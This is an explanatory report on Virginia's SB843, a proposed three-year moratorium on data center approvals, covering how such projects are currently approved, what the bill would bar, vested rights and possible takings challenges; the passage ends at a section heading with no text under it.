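# Virginia's SB843 and the proposed three-year halt to data center approvals

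## What is SB843, and how are data centers approved in Virginia now?

Senate Bill 843 (SB843) would stop Virginia's local governments and state agencies from approving new data centers for three years, from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030. State senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, filed it for the General Assembly session that opens in January 2027, so the legislature has not yet taken it up.

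Perry released the draft on October 13, 2026 (Potomac Local News, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*, 2026). She filed it with Danica Roem, a Democratic senator from Prince William County (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). Perry, a former prosecutor, represents the part of Loudoun known as Data Center Alley (Thompson, *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2026). The area has the highest concentration of data centers in the world.

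Both senators had worked on narrower data center bills in the 2026 session. Perry's SB339 would have directed the state's utility regulator to consider the transmission costs that data centers cause. Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* lists it among the session's defeated measures. Roem's SB94 would originally have limited data centers to land zoned for industry, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026). Legislators changed it to require developers of very large sites to study their noise instead. The Senate agreed to the final text by 29 votes to 10 on March 14, 2026, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Siting of data centers; site assessment, high energy facility* (2026). That requirement is now part of the approval process that SB843 would suspend.

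### Data centers in Virginia

A data center is a building full of computers that store, process and send data for websites, email, streaming, banks and other services. A modern one looks like a warehouse or distribution center from the outside. It has servers, storage drives, network equipment, cooling machinery and backup diesel generators. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), is the most thorough public account of the industry in the state. JLARC is the General Assembly's research and oversight body, and its staff conducted more than 250 interviews for the study.

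Data centers differ from other warehouses in how much electricity they use. A small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts and a larger one 100 or more, while a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10. Companies now tend to build several data centers together on one campus, and some campuses need more than 1,000 megawatts.

Artificial intelligence has increased demand further. AI applications need a lot of computing power and storage, and their servers often add graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to doing many calculations at once, to the usual processors. GPUs use more power, so AI data centers tend to be larger and use more electricity than earlier ones. AI may also change where companies build. Bank transactions have to reach a nearby data center quickly, but training a large language model can tolerate delay, and JLARC expects that some of this work could go to places far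 from the established markets.

Virginia had about 150 data center sites in December 2024, according to official figures from JLARC. They held around 340 buildings and used roughly 5,050 megawatts of power, about what 2 million Virginia households need. At least 70 more sites were under development as of September 2024, and more than half of those had full local approval, were already under construction, or both. The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026), which carries reporting from the news site Virginia Mercury, gives a newer figure of over 680 facilities "operational or planned". Because that figure includes projects that have not been built, the increase over two years doesn't show that the number of working data centers has doubled.

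The geography is clearer. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties, all in Northern Virginia, hold 80 percent of the state's industry, and Loudoun alone has about half. CBS News' *Data center building boom stirs pushback in state and local politics* puts Loudoun's total at around 200, which fits JLARC's estimate if CBS was counting buildings. Most of the rest are around Richmond and in Mecklenburg County, on the North Carolina border. But growth is spreading south along Interstate 95, and in 2024 JLARC found seven localities without a single data center that had recently approved a campus or had an application pending. ("Locality" is the Virginia term for a county, city or town.)

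### One project, from zoning to power lines

Suppose a developer wants to build a 150-megawatt data center campus on farmland in a Virginia county. No single office can approve the project. The county decides whether a data center is allowed on the land, and the project then needs separate approvals for its layout, buildings, generators and electricity supply. These steps often overlap, but their logical order is as follows.

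| Step | Who decides | Does a by-right project need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | County board of supervisors, or city or town council | No |
| Special exception or special use permit | The board or council, unless it delegates the power to a board of zoning appeals | No |
| Site plan | The locality, usually through its staff | Yes |
| Building permit | The local building official | Yes |
| Air permit for backup generators | Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) | Yes, if possible emissions are high enough |
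| Electric service and interconnection | The electric utility | Yes |
| New high-voltage power line | State Corporation Commission (SCC) | Only if the site needs a new line |

**Zoning.** A locality's zoning ordinance divides its land into zones and lists the uses permitted in each. In each zone, a data center may be allowed by right, allowed only with special permission, or prohibited. Data centers are normally prohibited on land zoned for farming, so the developer asks the county to rezone the parcel, for example to industrial. Rezoning requires a public hearing and a vote by the elected board of supervisors. The county's long-term comprehensive plan guides the vote, but the board doesn't have to follow it. Loudoun's board, for example, approved a project named True North even though the plan did not support data centers in that area and county staff had recommended denial.

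The new zone may still require case-by-case permission for a data center, called a **special exception** or **special use permit**. The elected board usually grants or refuses it, often after a hearing, and can attach conditions such as lower buildings or a wider strip of open land at the property line. The board has similar leverage in a rezoning because it can weigh what the developer is willing to promise.

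At 150 megawatts, the imaginary campus also falls under the law that grew out of Roem's SB94. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) requires a locality to obtain two documents before it approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for a new site of 100 megawatts or more. One is the developer's assessment of how the site's sound would affect homes and schools within 500 feet. The other is a form from the electric utility describing the substations and transmission voltage the site would need. The locality may also ask for a study of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The law doesn't require any particular finding, so a locality can still approve a noisy project.

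**Site plan and building permit.** Once the use is settled, the developer submits a site plan, or plan of development, showing the exact position of buildings, roads, drainage and landscaping. The county checks the plan against its ordinances and must approve it if it complies, even if the board now dislikes the project. The local building official then checks the construction drawings against the statewide building code and issues the building permit. Most data centers also need a stormwater permit from either DEQ or the locality, and those that disturb a wetland need permission from DEQ and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers.

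The average Virginia data center site has permits for 54 generators, nearly all of them diesel. DEQ requires an air permit for any new development that could emit more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so data centers with diesel generators usually need one. The permit covers the whole site and caps its total yearly emissions. It also allows the type of generator that most data centers use to run only during emergencies and routine tests. A campus that ran on its generators through a long blackout would probably reach its cap within days.

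**Electric service.** The developer needs a utility to supply the power. In much of the state that is Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, but many new campuses are being built in areas served by electric cooperatives, which their customers own. The utility and PJM, which coordinates the grid across Virginia and several other states, study how such a large new load would affect the transmission system and how to connect it safely. If the utility cannot keep up with demand, its main option is to make the customer wait. In 2024 JLARC found that utilities appeared able to delay a large customer when transmission lines were the problem, but that the law was less clear when the shortage was in power generation. It recommended that the General Assembly clarify the law by letting utilities delay service in both cases, but never refuse it.

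Large data centers often connect directly to the high-voltage network. If that requires a new transmission line, the utility generally has to ask the SCC, the state's utility regulator, for a certificate of public convenience and necessity. The SCC hears the request as a formal case. It must find that the line is necessary, that it will not materially harm reliability or rates, and that the route avoids or minimizes damage to scenery, historic sites, the environment and human health. The certificate overrides local zoning for the line, though substations still go through local zoning. The county can testify, or join the case as a party and cross-examine the utility's witnesses, but for most lines it has no vote. As a result, a county board that approves a data center can create demand for a power line through a neighboring county whose board had no vote on either project.

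### What by-right projects skip

A developer who finds land where the zoning already allows data centers can avoid the first two steps. The elected board does not vote on the use, and the county cannot demand anything beyond what its ordinance already requires. In the Bren Mar area of Fairfax County, an industrial parcel beside two townhouse complexes had a required setback of only 40 feet, though the developer voluntarily planned a wider one. In Prince William County, similar zoning let a company build a data center by right beside the Great Oak neighborhood. Residents first reported the noise to county police in May 2022, and the owner had still not satisfied all of them by October 2024.

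By-right projects also don't need the 2026 noise assessment, which the law requires only for rezonings, special exceptions and special use permits. These projects still need a site plan, a building permit and a power supply, and usually an air permit.

By the time of JLARC's study, Fairfax and Loudoun had both reduced the number of zones that allow by-right data centers. In March 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that Loudoun was considering requiring a special exception in the last three districts that still allowed them. SB843 would also affect by-right projects. Scott (2026) reported in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* that the approvals it would bar localities from giving include site plans and plans of development, which every project needs.

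### Why the state can overrule a county

On this account, counties make the most important decisions about where data centers go, but their authority to do so comes from the state. Virginia follows the Dillon Rule, a legal doctrine under which a locality has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant fairly implies, and those essential to its existence as a local government. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a locality has a power, it does not have it.

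When JLARC's staff asked local planners, government attorneys and an elected official whether a county could consider a data center's likely water use before approving it, some thought it could, others thought it could not, and some did not know. They were similarly unsure whether a county could require sound studies. JLARC advised the General Assembly to grant these powers explicitly, and the 2026 siting law partly does so for the largest sites.

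Local officials have looked to the state for a pause, which is a much bigger step than a water study. In August 2026, Prince William supervisor Kenny Boddye asked state leaders to give localities explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and other resource-intensive projects while officials study the effects. Kiser (2026), in *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*, reported that the request followed a 4–2 vote by Spotsylvania County's supervisors to urge Governor Abigail Spanberger to enact a statewide moratorium. Boddye wanted a power that each county could choose to use, but SB843 takes Spotsylvania's approach and would bind every locality, including any that would welcome a data center for the tax revenue.

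The General Assembly can pass such a law because counties get their power to rezone land and approve site plans from state statutes, and a later statute can suspend that power for one type of building. DEQ and the SCC also act under state law, so the General Assembly can limit what they approve in the same way.

Virginia has traditionally left land use to its localities. In 2024 JLARC considered state restrictions on data centers as a way to protect farmland and forest, and called the idea "a profound change in the state's involvement in local land use decisions". It saw no basis on those grounds for treating data centers differently from other large developments. Perry's case for SB843 relies much more on electricity, where data centers do differ from a warehouse or a shopping center of the same size.

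## What would the bill prohibit, and what planning does it call for?

SB843 would bar public officials from approving new data centers. Companies could still apply, and data centers already running could stay open. Three press accounts from October 2026 paraphrase the bill's clauses, and the bill's exact wording could settle the points on which they differ. Potomac Local News, summarizing a story in Loudoun Now, has the longest list of barred approvals. The other two accounts are Scott's summary of a Richmond Times-Dispatch story and an article in Williamsburg Yorktown Daily.

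For the imaginary 150-megawatt campus, the effects would be roughly these:

| What the campus needs | Available during the pause? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special use permit | No | Potomac Local News and Scott |
| Special exception | No | Potomac Local News |
| Site plan | No | Potomac Local News and Scott |
| Building permit | Probably | The accounts conflict |
| Air permit for backup generators | No | Potomac Local News and Scott |
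| Power line that serves only data centers | No | Williamsburg Yorktown Daily |
| Power line that also serves other customers | Apparently | Inferred from the same account |
| Utility's agreement to supply power | Unclear | Utilities are not state agencies |

### Local approvals

Site plans are the most important item on the local list because including them would stop a county from approving even by-right projects, which already meet every rule in its ordinance. A bill that barred only rezonings and special permits would let those projects proceed. Scott also lists plans of development, which makes it harder for a locality to argue that its own procedure falls outside the ban.

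A county board could presumably still accept applications, hold hearings and reject projects. HB1515, a House moratorium bill from 2026, would bar only "final approval" of the same kinds of application, according to the Virginia General Assembly's text. If SB843 has similar wording, county staff could review applications throughout the three years and have them ready for a vote on July 1, 2030. State law also sets deadlines for acting on site plans, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the bill would suspend them.

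The accounts differ on whether the bill covers building permits. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that localities, DEQ and the SCC could not approve "any data center building permits". But DEQ and the SCC don't issue building permits, so the newspaper was probably using the term loosely for any permission to build. Neither of the other two accounts lists building permits, and HB1515 doesn't include them either.

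Under the likelier reading, a developer who had an approved site plan by June 30, 2027 could still get building permits afterward. That would matter a great deal, because many of the sites JLARC counted as under development in 2024 already had full local approval. Some of those developers would still need something from the state, however, and whether they have a vested right to finish is a separate legal question.

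### State approvals and electricity

The ban on state approvals is much broader. Potomac Local News reported that the state could not issue any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other approval" for data center development or siting. The ban would also cover electric distribution service, interconnection, on-site generation and related services. Scott lists the SCC, DEQ and "any other state agency" as subject to it.

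DEQ could not give the 150-megawatt campus an air permit for its diesel generators, and it probably could not process the campus's stormwater registration either. Developers usually get coverage under a general state permit for construction runoff by filing a registration statement, which may be why the list includes registrations.

SB843 also covers on-site generation, so developers could not avoid the pause by producing their own power. A company facing a long wait for a utility connection can build gas turbines or fuel cells and run them as its main supply. If the bill covered only utility service, the pause might push developers toward these private power plants, which would cause more local air pollution than a grid connection.

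The clauses on utility service are harder to interpret. Distribution service means delivering electricity over local, lower-voltage lines, and interconnection is a customer's physical and contractual link to the grid. Utilities provide both under rates and terms that the SCC has approved in advance, and the SCC doesn't normally rule on each new customer. A ban on state approvals would therefore stop a connection only if the state still had something to approve, such as a certificate for a new line. Unless the bill also binds the utilities, Dominion or a cooperative could keep connecting data centers that had completed every other step before July 2027.

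Williamsburg Yorktown Daily describes this part differently, reporting that the bill would stop distribution lines, on-site power and related projects that "solely serve data centers". This may mean that the bill restricts the projects directly, whoever approves them. The word "solely" limits the restriction. A short line from a substation to one campus would qualify, but most high-voltage transmission lines also carry power for homes and other businesses. A utility could argue that a line built mainly for data centers also served the wider grid, and the SCC could then still approve it.

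When she announced the bill, Perry complained of "massive transmission lines" that threaten "our homes, schools, churches, and farms". SB843 would reduce the need for new lines by limiting new demand. It would probably not cancel a line that a utility has already proposed, especially one meant for data centers that localities approved years ago. The bill would help residents along such a route much less than residents near a proposed data center.

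### Size, expansions and renewals

None of the press accounts quotes a definition of "data center" or mentions a minimum size. Virginia's legislators often borrow an existing definition. Both HB1515 and the 2026 law on data center generators, the Virginia General Assembly's *H 507* (2026), refer to one in section 58.1-3506 of the state code, which deals with local property taxes. It covers facilities whose primary services are storing, managing and processing digital data, and the equipment it lists includes power and cooling systems of at least one megawatt.

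If SB843 uses the same definition, it would exempt a server room in an office building or a small college but almost no commercial data centers, since even a small one needs 5 megawatts or more. The state budget's new tax on data center electricity also has a one-megawatt floor, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. Other Virginia measures have much higher thresholds. The state's new noise assessment starts at 100 megawatts. Governor Spanberger's September 2026 plan would end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 megawatts, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*. A 10-megawatt project would fall below both thresholds, but a pause that started at one megawatt would cover it.

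A bigger uncertainty is whether the pause would cover expansions. Thompson described the bill as a pause on "new" data centers, as did *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026). A campus built on farmland would be new, but the word is less clear when a company adds a fourth building to a campus with three. The company could argue that the data center is the whole campus, not the new building. Because so many new projects are campuses, a good deal of Virginia's data center growth could depend on which reading prevails.

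The February 2026 version of SB94, in the Virginia General Assembly's text, exempted expansions at existing or approved sites, with a limit of 100 megawatts. No press account describes a similar exemption in SB843, or any exemption for renewed permits. If an operating data center needed DEQ to change its air permit so it could replace old diesel generators with cleaner ones, a ban on any permit for on-site generation might block the replacement, even though nobody is building anything new. Nobody seems to want that result, and a short amendment would prevent it.

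### Dates and enforcement

The pause would begin on July 1, 2027, when most laws from the 2027 session will take effect. That is more than eight months after Perry released the draft. Until then, developers can seek approvals under the current rules, and the bill may encourage them to hurry. County boards can refuse to rush a rezoning, but they have no similar power over a by-right site plan.

The pause would end on July 1, 2030, unless the General Assembly passed another law to extend it or repeal it early.

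The press accounts mention no penalty, no agency in charge of enforcement and no right for residents to sue. A penalty may be unnecessary, because the bill restricts officials rather than developers. If a county approved a site plan in violation of the law, opponents could ask a court to cancel the approval. Enforcement would be harder if a developer applied to build something else, such as a research building with a very large computing floor. A local zoning official would normally decide whether that is a data center, and officials in different counties might decide differently, so a precise definition would help more than a fine.

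### Does the bill require a plan?

Perry presents the pause as a response to growth that the state has failed to manage. Potomac Local News quotes her as saying the industry "has grown unchecked and without guardrails for years". She also argued that Virginia should stop "rubber-stamping" new data centers while it can't manage the existing ones. This explains why SB843 would apply to every locality and state agency at once. If the problem is that officials approve projects one at a time and nobody considers their combined effects, a pause in a single county or agency wouldn't fix it.

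The same outlet says the bill is meant to give Virginia time to develop a plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and ratepayers. But no press account describes a clause requiring such a plan, or mentions who would write it, what it must contain or when it would be due. Planning therefore appears to be the reason for the pause, not a requirement of the bill.

Virginia's 2026 budget has a good example of an actual planning requirement. It gives DEQ until July 1, 2027 to set criteria for "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", where evaporation from cooling systems could harm the water supply for other users. Data centers in those areas will have to use air cooling, closed-loop cooling or something more efficient, as far as practicable. Because the provision names an agency, a task and a date, the public will know who is responsible if the work is late. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's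 *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* describes the provision.

The General Assembly could add similar instructions to SB843 or to another bill, such as HB591, on a statewide data center policy, which legislators carried over to the 2027 session (DLA Piper, 2026). The budget also created a joint legislative subcommittee, but its subject is data center taxes, according to the law firm Whiteford's *Virginia Enacts Energy Consumption Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

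If a plan required changes in state law, planners would have less than the full three years to write it. The General Assembly would need to pass the changes in its 2030 session for them to take effect by July 1 of that year, the pause's fixed end date. Planners would therefore have to finish by about the end of 2029, two and a half years after the pause began. Virginia's governors can't serve consecutive terms, so a new governor will also take office in January 2030.

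### What a plan would have to decide

Planners would begin with a forecast of how much electricity data centers will use, and the forecasts vary widely. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the power industry, estimated that data centers could account for 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity consumption by 2030, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. They already account for more than 20 percent. If all other consumption stays the same, data centers would use about twice as much electricity at 57 percent as at 39 percent. Utilities that build for the high estimate could end up with expensive equipment that nobody needs, while building for the low one could leave them short of power.

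In early 2026, Delegate Josh Thomas supported a proposal that would have the SCC consider whether there was enough energy, capacity and grid infrastructure, explaining that "we need an adult in the room" (Cardinal News, 2026). He wanted the SCC to examine PJM's projections for Virginia and ask whether they fit the state's long-term plans.

A plan would also need to cover what happens when the grid can't support a proposed data center. Virginia's utilities generally have a duty to serve new customers in their territory. The plan could follow JLARC's advice and make data centers wait until the grid is ready. It could also let the SCC turn projects away, which would be a much larger change, or leave the decision with counties. HB1112, another 2026 proposal, would let local governments consider data centers' effects on the grid when they write zoning ordinances, according to Prince William County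 (2026).

The weakness of the county approach is that each county reviews only its own projects. Virginia Conservation Network, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, complains that localities approve data centers without considering their cumulative impacts. That criticism is sound for the grid, because ten counties could each approve a campus that the grid could handle alone, and together the ten could require several new transmission lines. A state plan could steer data centers toward places where the grid has spare capacity, but some counties would then lose projects they wanted. A plan that only published maps and advice would avoid that conflict, but developers could ignore the plan.

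The effect on ratepayers depends mostly on how regulators divide costs. Suppose a new line costs $100 million a year, and the utility needs it only because of data centers, which make up 30 percent of the demand on its system. If regulators divide the cost by share of demand, data centers pay $30 million and everyone else pays $70 million. If regulators charge the customers who caused the expense, data centers pay all of it. Real costs are harder to assign because a new line often makes service more reliable for other customers too. A line also lasts for decades, and a data center might close or use less power than its owner predicted, so a plan would have to specify who pays for the line if that happens.

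Some of this work has already begun. A 2025 law, HB2084, requires the SCC to determine whether Dominion and Appalachian Power, the main utility in southwestern Virginia, divide their customers into reasonable classes for setting rates. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025), the SCC must also consider whether new or separate classes would be reasonable. In November 2025 the SCC approved a separate class for Dominion's largest customers. A plan would have to address whether this class protects households well enough, and whether customers of other utilities need the same protection. Federal regulators oversee the transmission charges that Virginia's utilities pay through PJM, so a state plan could change how utilities divide those charges among their customers but not the total.

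### If the pause ends without a plan

On July 1, 2030, localities and state agencies would regain the power to approve data centers, whether or not anyone had written a plan. The measures Virginia adopted in 2026 are separate from the pause and would still apply. Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom* lists several of them. Large projects would still need a noise assessment, and new projects would need backup generators that meet the federal Tier 4 emissions standard or an equivalent. Royal Examiner reported that residents near data centers had raised concerns about diesel fumes from the dirtier Tier 2 generators, and that DEQ must deny air permits for new generators that don't meet the requirement.

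Data centers would also still pay the electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 150-megawatt campus running at full power all year would use about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours and owe roughly $14.5 million. The SCC collects the tax monthly, under the Virginia General Assembly's budget. But the tax doesn't change how a utility divides the cost of a power line among customers, and none of these measures limits total demand on the grid.

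Even without a plan, the pause would give utilities three years to build lines and power plants for data centers that already have approval, while fewer new requests arrived. But developers would know the end date from the start, so they could buy land, prepare drawings and submit everything in the summer of 2030. Counties and utilities would then face three years of applications at once. If no new rules were ready by then, the pause would only have delayed much of the growth that Perry wants to control.

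New York's proposed moratorium, Senate Bill 9144, would instead last until state agencies issued new regulations, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Slow planning would prolong that pause, so opponents of data centers would benefit from delay and the industry would have a reason to want the rules finished. Because SB843 has a fixed end date, developers and the counties that want them can be sure that the pause will end, but the industry gains if planning fails. A planning deadline in late 2029, with a named agency responsible for meeting it, would reduce that problem without making the pause indefinite.

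## What would happen to projects already under way, and could the pause be challenged?

Many of the data centers that SB843 might affect are already partway through approval. A developer may have a rezoning but no site plan, or a site plan but no power. No press account mentions an exemption for such projects, so their owners would probably turn to Virginia's law on vested rights, which protects some projects when the rules change. The General Assembly wrote that law for local zoning, and it may not help much against a statewide ban that also covers air permits and electricity.

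As of early December 2026, no law firm, court or state agency appears to have published a legal analysis of SB843, so the best guides are existing statutes and court decisions about other kinds of development.

### How a project gains a vested right

Virginia landowners don't generally have a right to keep their current zoning. A locality can change it even if someone bought the land expecting to use it in a certain way, according to the law firm Bean Kinney's *I Know My Vested Rights*. The main exception is in section 15.2-2307 of the state code, the Code of Virginia's *Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses*. An owner gains a vested right in a land use by meeting three conditions:

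1. The owner has a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project and is still in effect.
2. The owner relies on that act in good faith.
3. Because of that reliance, the owner takes on extensive obligations or spends substantial sums while diligently pursuing the project.

The statute lists seven kinds of qualifying government act. The most relevant for data centers are a rezoning for a specific use, a special exception or use permit with conditions, and an approved site plan or plan of development. A zoning administrator's written decision that a specific use is permissible also qualifies, once nobody can appeal or change it.

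Informal assurances may not be enough to establish a vested right. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen* (2014, opinion by Justice McClanahan), the Supreme Court of Virginia held that a landowner could not base a vested right on a "compliance letter" from the county zoning administrator.

A developer also can't claim a vested right from a rezoning that a court has cancelled, however much it has spent. Prince William County rezoned land beside the Manassas battlefield for Digital Gateway, a large data center complex, but the Virginia Court of Appeals stopped the project. The county's board decided in April 2026 not to appeal, according to News From The States' *Local governments race to attract data centers*.

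### A hypothetical: four projects on July 1, 2027

Suppose four developers are each working on a 150-megawatt campus with diesel backup generators when the pause begins. One campus is under construction and already has its building permits, air permit and grid connection.

| Status on July 1, 2027 | What SB843 would stop | What vesting might protect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a rezoning | The rezoning and every later approval the bill covers | Nothing | Very little |
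| Rezoned for a data center, no site plan | The site plan and air permit | The right to use the land for a data center | Whether that right includes a site plan during the pause |
| Site plan approved, no air permit or grid connection | The air permit and perhaps the connection | The approved use and layout | Whether the utility could still connect it |
| Under construction | Little, unless it needs another approval | The building and its use | Later phases and changes to permits |

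**A developer seeking a rezoning** may have spent millions of dollars on land, engineers and lawyers, but it has no approval that it could have relied on. In a case that Judge Jonathan Apgar (2019) summarized, a company called Greengael claimed a vested right to build a subdivision that the county had refused to approve. It lost because there was no significant government act to rely on. The developer of a by-right site with no approved site plan would have much the same problem, unless it had a final written decision from the zoning administrator.

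A rezoning for a specific use can support a vested right before the owner has detailed plans for the whole property. In a Suffolk case published by Virginia Courts, the city's zoning administrator decided that the developer Etheridge could build only an office or commerce park on land the city had rezoned for homes in 1988. The trial court sided with Etheridge, who had relied on the rezoning and spent substantial funds. A data center developer would need similar evidence of spending, and a general rezoning to industrial use might not be specific enough.

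Even with a vested right, this developer would need a site plan. The statute protects a vested use from "a subsequent amendment to a zoning ordinance", and the law firm Hirschler (2019) likewise describes it as protection against changes in local land use ordinances. But SB843 would be a state law, and it would leave the land's zoning as it is. The state could argue that the developer keeps its right to build a data center and has to wait until 2030 to use it. The developer could reply that a right to build is worth little if the county can't approve the plans. The statute doesn't settle this, because it was written to deal with localities that changed their own rules.

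The General Assembly could also override the statute, since one legislature can change what an earlier one enacted. But it couldn't override the state or federal constitution, so a developer with a strong vested right might still have a constitutional claim.

A developer with an approved site plan but no air permit or power has a good claim to the approved use and layout if it has also spent heavily, because an approved site plan is on the statute's list. If, as seems likely, the bill doesn't cover building permits, the county could let the developer start construction.

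But the developer would then have a building that it couldn't operate. DEQ could not issue the air permit for its generators, and a vested right to the site plan probably wouldn't entitle the developer to one, because the vested rights statute lists only land use decisions. The developer might avoid needing the permit by using batteries or much cleaner generators, but it would still need electricity from the grid. The bill would block any new line that needed SCC approval and served only this campus. It would also rule out most private power plants by banning approvals for on-site generation.

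The substation could also be an obstacle. Substations generally need local zoning approval even when the SCC approves the line, according to the law firm Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026). If the approved site plan didn't include the substation, the utility might need a separate local approval, and the press accounts don't make clear whether the bill would let the county grant it.

The bill could stop projects that already have full local approval. Many planned sites do, so it could affect a large part of the industry's planned growth. The law firm McGuireWoods had already warned developers in *Data Center Legislation* (2026) that existing approvals were at risk, after Pennsylvania's governor removed data centers from a fast-track permit program that had admitted them.

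A campus **under construction** is the safest of the four. The vested rights statute prevents a zoning ordinance from making a building illegal and subject to removal if its owner relied in good faith on a building permit and spent substantial sums. SB843 doesn't appear to create a risk of removal anyway. It would mainly affect approvals the campus still needed, such as a site plan for a later building or a change to its air permit.

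New York's Senate Bill 9144 would leave existing permits alone but would apply to any further permit an unfinished data center needs, whether to build or to begin operating, according to DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. The press accounts of SB843 don't mention permission to begin operating. If the Virginia bill leaves that out, a finished campus with power and an air permit could open during the pause.

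If a developer rushes to get a site plan approved before July 2027 because of the bill, a court might have to decide whether the developer relied on that approval in good faith.

### Can the state do what a county can't?

The leading Virginia case on development moratoriums began in Fairfax County. In January 1974 the county's board cited "unprecedented and rapid growth" and stopped accepting site plans and several other kinds of application until June 30, 1975, while it rewrote its comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance. The board wanted to prevent landowners from rushing to get approvals under the old rules before the new ones were ready. Landowners whose plans the county had rejected sued and won.

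Justice Cochran wrote for the Supreme Court of Virginia in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975) that, under the Dillon Rule, the county could not suspend site plan filings without authority from the state, and no statute gave it that authority. State law required officials to act on site plans promptly, and a court could enforce their duty to approve a plan that met the rules. The court did not decide whether the county could freeze rezonings and special permits, because those parts of the ordinance were not in dispute.

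Evidence in the case showed that Fairfax landowners had known for 11 months that a freeze was possible, but site plan and subdivision filings did not increase significantly in that time. This is only weak reassurance that SB843 would not cause a rush of filings, because the bill has a published start date and affects companies with far more money at stake.

*Horne* is still the main obstacle to local moratoriums. In July 2026, when Loudoun's supervisors voted to study a county pause, county attorney Leo Rogers told them that Virginia law allows moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, such as Virginia Beach's delay of building permits during a water crisis. He also warned that a county pause probably couldn't cover applications that staff approve without a board vote, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

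None of this prevents a statewide pause, because the county in *Horne* lacked the state's permission and SB843 would come from the state itself. Cochran wrote that the balance between property rights and public welfare was "peculiarly a function of the General Assembly", subject to constitutional limits. The case settled that a county needs state authority to freeze site plans, and it strongly suggests that the General Assembly can order such a freeze. The court did not address how the constitution would apply to a three-year freeze on one industry.

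### Would the state owe landowners money?

The most likely constitutional claim is that the pause "takes" private property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts sometimes treat a strict regulation as a taking even when the owner keeps the land. Normally, an owner who won would receive compensation and the pause would stay in force.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar delay in 2002. A regional agency had missed its deadlines for writing a land use plan to protect Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, and halted development for a total of 32 months while it finished. Landowners argued that any such halt was automatically a taking, however good the reason for it. The court held that a moratorium during the writing of a comprehensive plan is not in itself a taking, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tahoe-Sierra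 Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

The Supreme Court decided *Tahoe-Sierra* by 6–3, and the majority reaffirmed the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), as Laughner (2002) reported. Under that test, a court considers how much a rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and what kind of government action it is. Landowners would therefore not win automatically, but each could still argue that the pause is a taking in their own case.

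SB843's pause would last 36 months, only four more than the Tahoe halt, and it is milder in one respect because it bars only data centers. A landowner could still farm the property or build a warehouse on it. An owner still waiting for a rezoning would have a particularly weak claim, because the owner would have lost only the chance of an approval that the county could have refused anyway. A developer with an approved site plan would have a stronger claim, especially if it had paid a data center price for the land and already ordered equipment.

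The state's weak point is that SB843 does not appear to require a plan. The Tahoe agency needed the time to finish one that it was legally required to write. The Supreme Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and the state would find it harder to justify all three years if nobody in Virginia was writing a plan. A clause that assigned someone to write one and set a deadline would strengthen the state's defense.

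### Electric service and federal law

No published analysis explains how SB843 would interact with a utility's duty to serve new customers. Where that duty comes from state law, the General Assembly could suspend it for data centers, but would need to do so clearly. If the bill restricts only state agencies, a developer with an approved site plan could argue that Dominion still had to connect it whenever the connection needed no new state approval.

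The pause under HB1515, the House moratorium bill, would end once utilities had fulfilled all pending data center requests for distribution service, or on July 1, 2028 if that came first, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Siting of data centers; temporary moratorium*. This would give utilities time to catch up with the projects already waiting, whereas SB843 might leave some of those projects without power.

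SB843 could also, in theory, conflict with federal law, since federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and Congress could pass a law on AI infrastructure. But no published analysis applies either authority to SB843. In its September 2026 survey, McGuireWoods listed no federal measure that would block state pauses. One of the federal bills it listed, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a nationwide moratorium on new data centers.

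### Exempting approved projects

Legislators could prevent many of these disputes by stating which projects may continue. Even Fairfax's 1974 ordinance preserved approvals the county had already issued. Virginia's 2026 siting law, as codified, kept its exemption for smaller expansions at approved sites.

An exemption in SB843 would need to cover state permits and electric service as well as zoning, or a developer with an approved site plan still couldn't proceed. Legislators would also have to choose a cutoff. If they exempted only campuses under construction, developers with approved site plans would have the most reason to sue. Exempting every project with a rezoning would lead to fewer lawsuits, but much of the growth in electricity demand that Perry wants to control could continue during the pause.

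## Why did Perry move from regulation to a moratorium?

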